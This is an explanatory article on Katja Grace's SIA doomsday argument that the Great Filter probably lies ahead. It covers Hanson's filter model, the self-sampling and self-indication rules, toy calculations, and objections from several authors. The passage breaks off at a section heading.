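# The SIA doomsday argument that the Great Filter lies ahead

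## The Great Filter and reasoning from one's own existence

The SIA doomsday argument, which Katja Grace put forward in 2010, concludes that most of what stops lifeless planets from producing civilizations that spread across the stars probably still lies ahead of us. It applies the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, to the absence of any visible civilization beyond Earth. The word "doomsday" comes from an older argument, which predicts an early end for humanity from the fact that we live early in its possible history. SIA is a well-known way to avoid the older argument's conclusion, so it is awkward that SIA also leads to a gloomy forecast.

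### An empty sky

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the puzzle to a lunch in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the extraterrestrials were. Nobody has found any since. An expanding civilization is one that spreads across many stars or galaxies and visibly changes them. The Fermi observation is that we see no such civilization and that none has occupied our own region of space.

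Radio searches bear on this only weakly, since even total silence would be consistent with civilizations that don't broadcast towards us. Starr (2026), in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*, describes a recent search in which a team in China reanalysed the FAST radio telescope's 2021 observations of 33 planetary systems. Their software picked out 139,127 detections, and successive checks for human interference left two of note. An earlier analysis had already attributed one to a source on Earth. The other came from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf star about 238 light-years away, and remains an unconfirmed candidate.

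Heat is harder to hide, because a civilization that captures much of a star's light with a swarm of orbiting collectors (a Dyson sphere) has to shed that energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars in our galaxy and found a handful of candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra infrared came from distant galaxies that happen to lie almost directly behind the stars.

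Other teams have looked for the same glow from entire galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the light of 129 galaxies and found none that fitted better with Dyson spheres added. They inferred, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, examined 19,617 nearby galaxies and calculated that at most 0.016% could be turning a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into waste heat. Curtis and colleagues consider that bound less informative than it looks, because the method only caps the heat a galaxy could be giving off and the sample leaves out galaxies with the infrared colours of starbursts or active black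 holes. A heavily engineered galaxy might have the same colours.

These surveys cover a small fraction of the hundred billion or so galaxies in the observable universe, and our own solar system provides stronger evidence. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, points out that nobody from elsewhere has colonized Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart. A civilization expanding at close to the speed of light could have reached us from any of an enormous number of galaxies if it had started early enough, so the untouched solar system is evidence against such an expansion from any of them. Hanson grants that the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the maximum possible travel speed. If that speed is lower, anyone who has reached us by now must have come from a smaller number of places, and their absence needs less explanation.

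### The product of the steps

Hanson expects expansion mainly on evolutionary grounds. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few colonists from one society are enough to start the process even if everyone else stays home. Bostrom calculates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach all the planets in our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across, in a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed, they could do it in perhaps twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilization on one of them could have collapsed a thousand times, recovered each time, and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

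If expansion is feasible and somebody would attempt it, then the empty sky means that almost nothing ever gets that far. Hanson lays out the route in nine stages, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. the right kind of star system
2. a molecule that reproduces
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
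8. the stage humanity has reached
9. expansion through space

Let p₁ be the chance that a star has the right kind of system, and let each later p be the chance that a system which has reached one stage goes on to the next. The chance that a given star ends up as the source of an expanding civilization is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₉

The observable universe contains roughly N = 10²² stars. The expected number of expanding civilizations is N × P, and the Fermi observation limits how large it can be. If the cases were independent, the probability of a universe with no expanding civilizations would be about 5% for an expected number of 3, and practically zero for 100. So N × P cannot be much more than 1, and P cannot be much more than 10⁻²². In an appendix, Hanson reaches the same figure more carefully, by counting only civilizations that began early enough for a near-light-speed expansion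 to have arrived here by a million years ago.

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes P so small. In a later post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, he describes it as the "sum total of all the obstacles" between dead matter and a visible expanding civilization. These obstacles could be many moderate ones rather than a single dramatic barrier. Eleven steps that each let through one candidate in a hundred would be enough, since 100¹¹ = 10²².

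For anyone living at stage 8, the natural place to cut the product is at stage 8. Write e for the chance that a star system gets as far as a human-stage civilization, and q for the chance that such a civilization goes on to become an expanding one:

e = p₁ × … × p₈  q = p₉  e × q ≤ about 10⁻²²

A small e means a large early filter, and a small q means a large late one. Dividing by e gives a ceiling on q of 1 ÷ (N × e), so a larger e lowers the ceiling. N × e is the number of civilizations that have ever reached our stage. If a hundred billion have reached it and none has expanded, the chance of expanding from here can hardly be better than one in a hundred billion.

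| Chance e of reaching our stage | Expected human-stage civilizations | Ceiling on q |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²² | about 1 | no late filter required |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | about 100 billion, one per galaxy | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10⁻² | about 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Evidence that life starts easily is therefore bad news about our future. Hanson writes that if the past steps were easy, "our future failure to explode is almost certain", where exploding means expanding. A universe with only one human-stage civilization per galaxy would seem very empty to most people, yet half of the filter, counted in factors of ten, would still lie ahead. The bottom row is close to the case that Hanson (1996) called "truly terrifying" in a message headed *Re: The Great Filter*. In that case the filter is ahead of us, and he put our chance of starting a wave of colonization at 1 in 10²⁰. A tiny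 q need not mean extinction, because a civilization that survives for a billion years under a permanent ban on colonization also fails to expand.

Nothing so far determines which row of the table is correct. The Fermi observation limits the product but not how it is split. Earth's passage through the first eight stages doesn't help either, because every human-stage civilization has passed through them, whether it is one of 10²⁰ or the only one ever. Hanson's guess was close to the second row. He thought that most of the filter probably lay in the biological steps, which we understand least, and in illustrating the total he used a one-in-a-hundred chance that we avoid both destroying ourselves and permanently banning colonization.

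### Two rules for reasoning from existence

The rows do differ in how many people live in those civilizations, which might matter to someone living in one. Whether that number should affect what you believe depends on how you should treat your own existence as evidence, and philosophers have given two main answers.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself for this purpose: all humans, say, or all beings capable of following the argument. The phrase belongs to Bostrom's own statement of the rule, which the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Anthropic Bias*, his 2002 book, quotes in full. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), possible worlds gain probability in proportion to the number of observers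 in them who could be you. (Older texts can confuse here. As the reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption* explains, Bostrom used the name for a slightly different principle, and what most writers now call SIA is his SSA and SIA taken together.)

Grace illustrates the difference with a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads, or one person if it lands tails. You know only this and that you exist. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

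SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. The coin is fair and someone would exist whichever way it landed, so your existence is no evidence for either outcome. SIA weights each outcome by its population, so heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 2 and tails gets 1/2 × 1, which makes the probability of heads 2/3. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 tosses would land heads and produce 1,000 people, and about 500 would land tails and produce 500 people. SSA's 1/2 is the fraction of tosses that land heads, and SIA's 2/3 is the fraction of people who exist because of heads.

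Suppose now that the people wake in numbered rooms, with room 2 used only after heads, and you find that you are in room 1. This was certain after tails but had a probability of 1/2 after heads, so the discovery favours tails by two to one under either rule. A follower of SSA therefore lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, while a follower of SIA lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2, which is the fair coin's original probability.

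The pattern is general. Suppose that a possible world has prior probability P(w), contains n observers in your reference class, and contains k observers in exactly your situation, with exactly your evidence. Then

- under SSA its weight is P(w) × k/n
- under SIA its weight is P(w) × n × k/n, which is just P(w) × k

The n drops out of the second line, so SIA gives the same answer whatever the reference class, whereas SSA's answer can change. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000), which defends SIA, illustrates this with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. The humans are always in rooms 1 to 10, and you are one of them. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, SSA makes heads about 99% likely, because after tails you would most probably have been a chimpanzee.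 If it doesn't, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Olum finds it odd that the answer should depend on chimpanzees' mental capacities when you already know that you are not a chimpanzee. SIA has problems too, and many philosophers reject it.

### The classic doomsday argument

The classic doomsday argument applies the room-number step to the whole of human history. Brandon Carter and John Leslie introduced it, and J. Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen arrived at similar arguments independently. Olum illustrates it with round numbers. About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose that humanity either dies out fairly soon, after a total of 200 billion people, or lasts much longer and reaches a total of 200 trillion. The argument treats your place in the order of births as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. The chance of drawing any particular place is 1 in 200 billion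 if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. Your actual place, around number 60 billion, is therefore 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total, so by Bayes's rule the odds of an early end rise by the same factor. Even odds become 1,000 to 1, and an initial probability of 1% for the short history becomes about 91%.

That is the reasoning under SSA, with all humans as the reference class. Under SIA you have to take account of your existence before you come to your birth rank, and the long history contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been. Starting again from even odds, the fact that you exist makes it 1,000 to 1 in favour of 200 trillion. Your birth rank then counts 1,000 to 1 in favour of 200 billion, and the odds are even once more. The same thing happens with any pair of totals:

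P(total, given your rank) ∝ (1 ÷ total) × total × P(total) = P(total)

You keep whatever chance of an early end you had worked out on ordinary grounds, such as the risk of wars or asteroids. In terms of k, the cancellation works because each history contains exactly one person with your birth rank. But histories that put the Great Filter at different stages contain very different numbers of civilizations at our stage, and Grace argues that this difference makes doomsday more likely again.

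## Grace's argument, premise by premise

In *SIA doomsday*, posted on her blog on 23 March, Grace (2010) takes up Hanson's question of how far along the filter we are. She argues that most of the filter is probably still ahead, even if the steps behind us look about as hard as the steps to come. The argument needs five premises.

1. The Great Filter is large. Hardly any lifeless planet ever gives rise to an expanding civilization.
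2. We don't know where the filter lies. Ordinary evidence leaves some chance that it comes before the human stage and some chance that it comes after.
3. SIA is the right rule for reasoning from your own existence.
4. You know that you live in a human-stage civilization, one at about our present level of technology that has not spread beyond its own planetary system.
5. For a filter of a given total size, worlds where it comes late contain more human-stage civilizations than worlds where it comes early.

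It follows that a late filter is more probable than the ordinary evidence makes it look.

Premise 5 follows from the limit on e × q. If the product stays fixed, a smaller chance q of expanding means a larger chance e of reaching our stage, so more planets reach it. Hanson had already warned that it would be bad news if our stage were easy to reach. Grace gives a new reason to think it was easy, based on SIA rather than biology.

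### Three planets and three stages

Grace's example simplifies the universe to three planets and the history of life to three stages, with ours in the middle. In every version, exactly one planet reaches the last stage. This represents the small chance of expansion that remains when we see nobody out there but have no reason to think expansion is impossible. The versions differ in where the other two planets stop, and Grace assumes that the three possible stopping points are equally likely to begin with. Hanson restated the argument the same month in *Very Bad News*, where he labels these points as before life, before intelligence and before space colonization.

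The table shows how many planets reach each stage. Each planet counts as one observer at every stage it reaches.

| Filter comes before | First stage | Human stage | Last stage | All observers | Share at human stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3/7 |

Under SIA, your existence multiplies the probability of each world by its population, so the odds go from 1:1:1 to 3:5:7. You then take into account that you are at the human stage, which means multiplying by the last column:

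3 × 1/3 : 5 × 1/5 : 7 × 3/7 = 1 : 1 : 3

The probability of a late filter has risen from 1/3 to 3/5. The result is the same if we exclude the first stage, which on Hanson's labels holds life without intelligence and so can hardly contain observers. The populations are then 2, 2 and 4, the shares at the human stage are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, and the odds are still 1:1:3.

Three planets are only a convenience. Suppose that there are N planets and that one of them still reaches the last stage. An early filter, in either position, lets one planet through to the human stage, while a late filter lets through all N. The odds become 1:1:N, and

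P(late filter) = N ÷ (N + 2)

In the three-planet version, "doom" is too strong a word, because a planet facing that late filter still has one chance in three of getting past it. Across the three worlds, we could be on any of N + 2 planets at the human stage, all with equal weight. Three of them, one per world, go on to expand, so our overall chance of expanding is 3 ÷ (N + 2). Someone who kept treating the three worlds as equally likely would put that chance at about two in three when N is large.

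| Planets | P(late filter) under SIA | Our chance of expanding, worlds equally likely | Our chance of expanding, under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 67% | 0.3% |

So the pessimistic conclusion comes from the number of planets, which in reality is enormous. The real filter could also have several steps, some behind us and some ahead, but even a small part ahead would make our prospects poor. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculates that if even a tenth of the filter's orders of magnitude lie ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonization is under 1%.

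Hanson had used SIA for years to argue against the classic doomsday argument. After seeing Grace's diagram, he wrote that he now "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. Stuart Armstrong, who works on anthropic reasoning, also accepted the model at first, but changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*, partly because the model leaves out what we know about the age of the galaxy.

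### Why SIA does not cancel this shift

In the classic doomsday argument, the boost that SIA gives to a populous future exactly offsets the penalty from learning your birth rank. The two effects don't cancel in Grace's argument, and her explanation of why grew out of her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). She divides the people in each possible world into those who are in your situation and those who are not, and treats the sizes of these two groups as separate dimensions along which worlds can differ.

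If a people are in your situation and b people are not, the SSA weight k/n is a ÷ (a + b) and the SIA weight k is a. When two worlds differ only in b, SSA favours the one with fewer other people, while SIA favours neither. Both favour the world with more people like you when the worlds differ only in a, but SIA does so more strongly.

Both cases appear in the three-planet example. The world where the filter comes before life and the world where it comes before intelligence each have one planet at the human stage, but the first has two other observers and the second has four. SSA favours the smaller world by 1/3 to 1/5, and multiplying by the populations, 3 and 5, makes the odds even again. This is a small version of the classic doomsday argument, since only the number of other observers varies.

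The world with the filter before intelligence and the world with the filter before colonization both have four observers at other stages, but the first has one planet at the human stage and the second has three. SSA therefore favours the late filter by 3/7 to 1/5, or a little over two to one. Under SIA, these fractions are multiplied by the total number of observers in each world, 7 and 5, which raises the odds to three to one. Across all three worlds, the late filter gets 45% under SSA with every observer in the reference class, and 60% under SIA.

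Grace observes that worlds differing in *a* are fairly uncommon in everyday problems, because we usually know more about the present population than about future ones. Other planets are an exception, because we can estimate how many humans have been born but have no idea how many civilizations at our level exist elsewhere. SIA gives extra weight to the larger possible numbers. Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily restore the optimistic view, since Grace concludes in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that SIA's main rivals mostly agree with it.

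### Support for the first three premises

Premises 1 and 2 allow the whole filter to lie behind us, and on ordinary grounds that may well be the best guess. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that once we treat our scientific uncertainty properly, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. They conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival. Suppose you gave a large early filter a probability of 30%, a large late filter 1%, and no large filter 69%. An empty sky rules out the last possibility but raises the probability of a late filter only to about 3%, because an early filter explains the silence just as well.

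This reply works against an argument from silence alone, but Grace's argument also compares how many people each explanation would place in our situation. In a universe of 1,000 planets where an early filter lets one through to our stage and a late filter lets through all of them, SIA changes the odds from 30 to 1 against a late filter to about 33 to 1 in favour. *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website, rates an early filter as highly plausible in itself and a late one as low to medium, but accepts that SIA shifts probability towards the late one. Under realistic uncertainty, the size of the shift depends on how widely the starting estimates range.

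The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the most disputed. SIA favours a crowded universe even before we consider astronomical evidence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls the resulting clash with observation an "SIA-fueled version of the Fermi paradox", and concludes that supporters of SIA need a mechanism that suppresses observers. A late filter resolves the clash differently, by allowing many civilizations like ours to exist but preventing almost all of them from expanding.

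The clash could also count against SIA. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine a reasoner, Alice, in a universe with N sites where life could arise. Each site has a chance θ of producing life, life has a chance φ of leading to conscious observers, and there is a tiny chance ε that this produces someone with exactly Alice's memories. The chance that Alice exists is then about N × θ × φ × ε, so it is higher if life is more common. If she initially gives each tenfold range of θ the same probability, learning that she exists makes her 99.9% sure that θ is above one in a thousand. Brewer and his co-authors think this is far too much to learn about distant planets just from existing.

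Their remedy is to multiply by the chance that Alice is the observer selected from all M observers who exist:

(ε × M) × (1 ÷ M) = ε, provided that M is at least 1

The M cancels, so Alice learns only that the universe contains at least one observer. If human-stage civilizations are the only observers in Grace's example, every world contains at least one, and the probability of a late filter stays at 1/3. But the same selection factor brings back the classic doomsday argument, as Brewer and colleagues accept. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* claims more generally that any view other than SIA must accept the classic argument along with stranger conclusions. If that is right, anyone who drops SIA to avoid Grace's conclusion must face the classic argument again.

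Xu points out in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that premise 5 also assumes, without stating it, that people in our apparent situation exist only on planets whose civilizations have not yet expanded. This would be false if expanding civilizations simulated their past.

### The objection that only Earth matches our evidence

Premise 4 greatly understates what you know. You know the mass of your planet, its distance from its star, the chemistry of its soil and which animals evolved on it. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, a forum post apparently by Tomasik, bases an objection on this. Leaving aside simulations and extremely distant exact copies of Earth, only one planet could give you the experiences you have. The inhabitants of other planets, even those with similar technology, know that they live somewhere else. So any hypothesis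 on which you exist contains exactly one planet that fits your evidence. If SIA counts only people with exactly your evidence, the count is one whether the filter is early or late, and your credences about the filter should not shift.

The objector later withdrew this and explained his mistake. He had compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth". Both descriptions already include your existence, so it can't help you choose between them. He should have compared how strongly each hypothesis predicts that you would exist on Earth.

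He illustrates this with four planets. With an early filter, exactly one of them has life, and with a late filter all four do. Assume for simplicity that you will exist if there is life on Earth. Then

P(you exist | early filter) = 1/4  P(you exist | late filter) = 1

Your existence is four times as likely if the filter is late, because the early filter would probably have stopped Earth too. If the two filters started out equally likely, this would raise the probability of the late one from 50% to 80%. The calculation doesn't count the people on the other three planets.

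One commenter gave an example with two places, in which there is a 25% chance that only Earth has life, a 25% chance that only Alpha Centauri does, and a 50% chance that both do. One inhabited place and two are therefore equally likely at first. Finding life on Earth eliminates the second case, which leaves a probability of one third that Earth is alone and two thirds that both are inhabited. This two-to-one shift is again the same as SIA would give by counting inhabited places, because when a hypothesis treats all planets alike, Earth's chance of being inhabited is the fraction of planets that are. In Grace's example, Earth's chances of reaching the human stage in the three worlds are 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which again gives 1:1:3.

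Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had reached a related result four years before Grace while assuming from the outset that only Earth fits. Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is his rule of updating on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. Those memories include the night sky, so in his model such a person can arise only on a planet of our sun. Let p be the unknown chance that this happens if nobody interferes. Other intelligent species arise elsewhere at a rate proportional to the same p, because the same unknown facts about chemistry and evolution apply to them. A second unknown, f, measures how likely such a species is to colonize Earth or make itself known to us. If V summarizes how many times and places could have produced a species able to affect us, the expected number that do so is f × p × V, and

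P(someone with your memories exists) = p × exp(−f × p × V)

The first factor favours a large p, meaning that intelligence arises easily. The exponential is the chance that nobody has interfered, and it falls quickly as f × p × V grows. If f is small, p can be large without Earth being overrun, so the update lowers estimates of f. This is bad news because f depends partly on how often technological civilizations avoid destroying themselves. In Neal's illustration, the average estimate for one factor in f falls from 0.111 to 0.089 as V rises from 0 to 10. The drop is modest, but his narrow starting range for that factor left little room for a larger one. He accepts that the result has a "doomsday" aspect but expects it to be much milder than the classic argument.

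Grace's argument assumes that the general odds apply to Earth. Neal describes a case where they don't. Suppose that two theories disagree about how common Earth-like planets are in most galaxies, but you know that both predict the same number in ours. Your existence is then equally likely on either theory and gives you no reason to prefer the one with more planets. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* goes further, comparing a theory on which Earth is certain to have life and no other planet does with one on which every planet has a 50% chance. SIA favours the first by two to one, however many planets there are. Grace's argument could therefore fail against an early filter that blocks other planets but not Earth. But a theory that makes an exception for Earth specifically has a very low prior probability, unless there is some independent reason to think that our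 planet was exempt.

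## How strong the shift is in a two-step model

Grace's example puts the whole filter at a single point. Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, uses a model that can split the filter between past and future in any proportion. Xu calls the chance of reaching our stage p_develops (e in the earlier calculations) and the chance of expanding from it p_expands (q). The model applies unchanged if we ignore simulated observers.

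### From 10% to 90%

Xu supposes that e × q has to be about 10⁻¹⁰ to fit the Fermi observation. This figure is only an illustration, and it implies a much milder filter than Hanson's 10⁻²². We don't know how the product divides between e and q, so e gets a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, which means each of the ten orders of magnitude in that range has a prior probability of 10%.

Under SIA, each value of e then gains weight in proportion to the number of human-stage civilizations it implies, which is proportional to e itself. The density of a log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/e, so multiplying by e leaves a constant. The probability that more than one star in ten produces a human-stage civilization changes as follows, with the top integrals running from 0.1 to 1 and the bottom ones from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1:

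- before SIA: ∫ (1/e) de ÷ ∫ (1/e) de = ln 10 ÷ ln 10¹⁰ = 10%
- after SIA: ∫ e × (1/e) de ÷ ∫ e × (1/e) de = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 90%

Since q equals 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ e, every value of e comes with a value of q.

| e, chance of reaching our stage | q, chance of expanding from it | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0.9% |
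| below 0.001 | above 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 0.1% |

So there is a 90% probability that our chance of expanding is below one in a billion. Averaged over the whole range, that chance falls from about 4% to about one in 430 million. Nearly all of the original 4% came from the bottom of the range, where human-stage civilizations are rare but usually expand, and SIA almost eliminates those cases. Xu remarks that nothing we know about existential risk or the feasibility of space travel seems to warrant such pessimism, so we would be drawing a surprising conclusion about the physical world from a "presumptuous philosophical argument". Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that cancels the multiplication by e, which would leave the 10% unchanged.

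The 90% doesn't depend on the size of the product. If e × q were 10⁻²², the top factor of ten would have a prior probability of about 4.5% instead of 10%, and SIA would still raise it to 90%. A log-uniform prior on e alone behaves the same way, however far down it reaches. This removes a difficulty that *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) describes. Nobody knows where such a prior should stop. If the only floor comes from the number of possible configurations of the observable universe, the prior probability of aliens within it is around 10⁻¹²², and hardly any evidence could overcome that.

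Lacki's own remedy is to treat the number of conditions intelligence requires as uncertain by orders of magnitude. Each condition multiplies the probability by some fraction, so the resulting prior is uniform in something close to the logarithm of the logarithm of e. Lacki assumes a practically infinite universe and so makes no update on our existence. Applying SIA to the same prior would put about 96% of the probability on values of e above 0.1. The two priors give very different probabilities to tiny values of e, but this difference hardly matters after applying SIA.

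### What silence shows without SIA

Even without SIA, there are good grounds for expecting a large early filter. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* attributes the opposite impression to multiplying single best guesses. In its toy calculation, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint for every factor gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

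The real uncertainties are far wider, most of all for the origin of life, where Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate about 200 orders of magnitude. Part of the reason is that the rate at which lifeless chemistry produces something able to evolve may fall exponentially with the size of the molecules needed, so ordinary uncertainty about their size makes the rate enormously uncertain. The three represent the uncertainty in the rate with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centre it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a generous choice that works against their conclusion. The model gives an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy, but also a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

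The probability of silence without a late filter limits how much an empty sky can raise the odds of one. Even with the most optimistic published values for everything except the origin of life, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives a 32% probability that we are alone. A perfect late filter would raise the probability of silence from about a third to certainty, so silence can multiply the odds of a late filter by about three at most.

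Updating each factor separately shows the same pattern. The median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on how one models the Fermi observation. The median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of about two at most. Bayesian updating lowers the estimate most for whichever factor was most uncertain to begin with, and here that factor is a past step.

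The result depends on this imbalance. It could change if we narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of a civilization becoming detectable were also very uncertain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let that chance vary only between 0.01 and 1. Lacki raises the possibility that the probability of intelligent life becoming starfaring is as tiny as some of the values allowed for the probability of its evolving, in which case the later step would resolve the Fermi paradox. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, used the same kind of two-step model to study whether finding alien life would be bad news for us, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. They found that the answer depends critically on the prior.

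### How SIA reverses the result

With SIA the imbalance no longer protects us. Suppose now that e and q are independent and that silence only sets a ceiling on their product, say Hanson's 10⁻²². For a given q, the largest permitted e is then about 10⁻²² ÷ q. If e is log-uniform over a very wide range, multiplying by e concentrates the weight just below this ceiling, so the total weight is proportional to the ceiling itself:

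weight of q after SIA ∝ (prior probability of q) × (1 ÷ q)

The odds of a future in which one in a million human-stage civilizations expands, relative to one in which they all do, therefore rise by a factor of a million. Silence alone could raise those odds by a factor of three. The 200 orders of magnitude don't help, because almost all the worlds they cover have hardly any civilizations like ours.

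After the update, the result depends on the lower tail of the prior on q. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* uses a log-uniform range from 10⁻⁴ to 1 for this factor and deliberately omits more severe late filters because the post is about how far civilizations spread. One commenter objected that the implied average, a chance of about 10% that a civilization colonizes space, was too pessimistic. The author agreed about the average but replied that the range was too optimistic because it excluded lower values, which are the ones that matter under SIA. The formula supports this reply, since it would put about 90% of the probability between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the lowest factor of ten in the range, and extending the range downward would shift the probability lower still.

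### A one-in-a-billion prior

Grace made a bolder claim about such tails in 2010, which Xu quotes. Suppose you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and that otherwise the late filter is one order of magnitude or less. Grace writes that after applying SIA, you would still be "fairly confident in the large future filter".

Whether this is right depends on how large the filter is. If the whole filter spans T orders of magnitude, then e × q = 10⁻ᵀ. If half of it lies ahead, e = 10^(−T/2). If only one order of magnitude lies ahead, which is the version of the alternative least favourable to Grace, e = 10^(−(T − 1)). SIA multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first value to the second, 10^(T/2 − 1).

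| Whole filter, T | Late half | Factor from SIA | Odds from a one-in-a-billion start | P(half the filter lies ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 orders | 10⁴ | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 16 | 8 orders | 10⁷ | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 10 orders | 10⁹ | even | 50% |
| 22 | 11 orders | 10¹⁰ | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | 12 orders | 10¹¹ | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Grace's claim holds with Hanson's figure of 22 orders of magnitude. It fails badly for the product in Xu's example, where half of the filter is too small for SIA to make up for a starting probability of one in a billion. The result also depends on how one counts the opportunities. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates, from assumptions about planet formation and travel speed, that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have sent colonists here by now. Measured per planet, the necessary filter is only about 16 orders of magnitude,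 and a late filter that makes up half of it would end up with a probability of roughly 1%.

The strength of the shift depends on the size of the late filter rather than its share of the whole filter. A late filter of m orders of magnitude gains a factor of 10 to the power (m − 1) over a late filter of one order, whatever the total. If its prior odds against the one-order filter are one to a billion, it must be larger than ten orders of magnitude to become the more probable of the two.

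But one in a billion is a very confident starting probability, since it would mean being almost certain that no undiscovered obstacle makes interstellar colonization impossible. Someone who began with a 1% probability of a large late filter would reach even odds with a filter of just three orders of magnitude, which one civilization in a thousand gets through.

### How crowded the neighbourhood can be

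In Xu's example, the median estimate of e after SIA is about 0.5, which would mean that about half of all stars produce a human-stage civilization at some time. Xu points out that this estimate is too high, because if such civilizations were that common, some should be close enough for us to notice. SIA therefore raises e only until an apparently empty galaxy becomes very unlikely.

How soon that happens depends on how far away we could detect them and for how long. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* collects estimates that a distant observer could pick up humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 18 parsecs, or 59 light-years. Roughly 2,500 stars lie within that distance. If a typical civilization is detectable for 100 years out of its star's ten billion, the expected number detectable at any moment is about 0.00001 even with e at 0.5, so our failure to detect any is almost no evidence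 against many civilizations having existed.

Civilizations that remain detectable for 100 million years are a different matter. The expected number is then 2,500 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 12, and the probability of hearing none of them, supposing that we had searched every star thoroughly, is about four in a million. The general formula for the combined weight per factor of ten is

e × exp(−25 × e)

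where 25 is the number of stars in range multiplied by the fraction of time for which a civilization is detectable. The weight peaks at e = 1/25, where we should expect one detectable neighbour. In Xu's example q would then be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, about twelve times its value at e = 0.5 but still hopeless.

A much longer detection range would make more difference. If we could notice these long-lived civilizations anywhere in a galaxy of 300 billion stars, the peak would move down to e ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With Xu's product, q would then be about 0.3, which leaves hardly any late filter. But with Hanson's product of 10⁻²², q would still be only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Silence in our own galaxy therefore can't undo the shift on its own if the absence of expanding civilizations extends over billions of galaxies.

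The limit also affects what kind of late filter to expect. Suppose two kinds are equally likely beforehand and both stop almost all civilizations from expanding, but one silences them within a century and the other leaves them detectable for 100 million years. With the 18-parsec range and a thorough search, SIA and the local silence together would favour the first kind by about 25 to one.

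## The argument with civilizations that expand between galaxies

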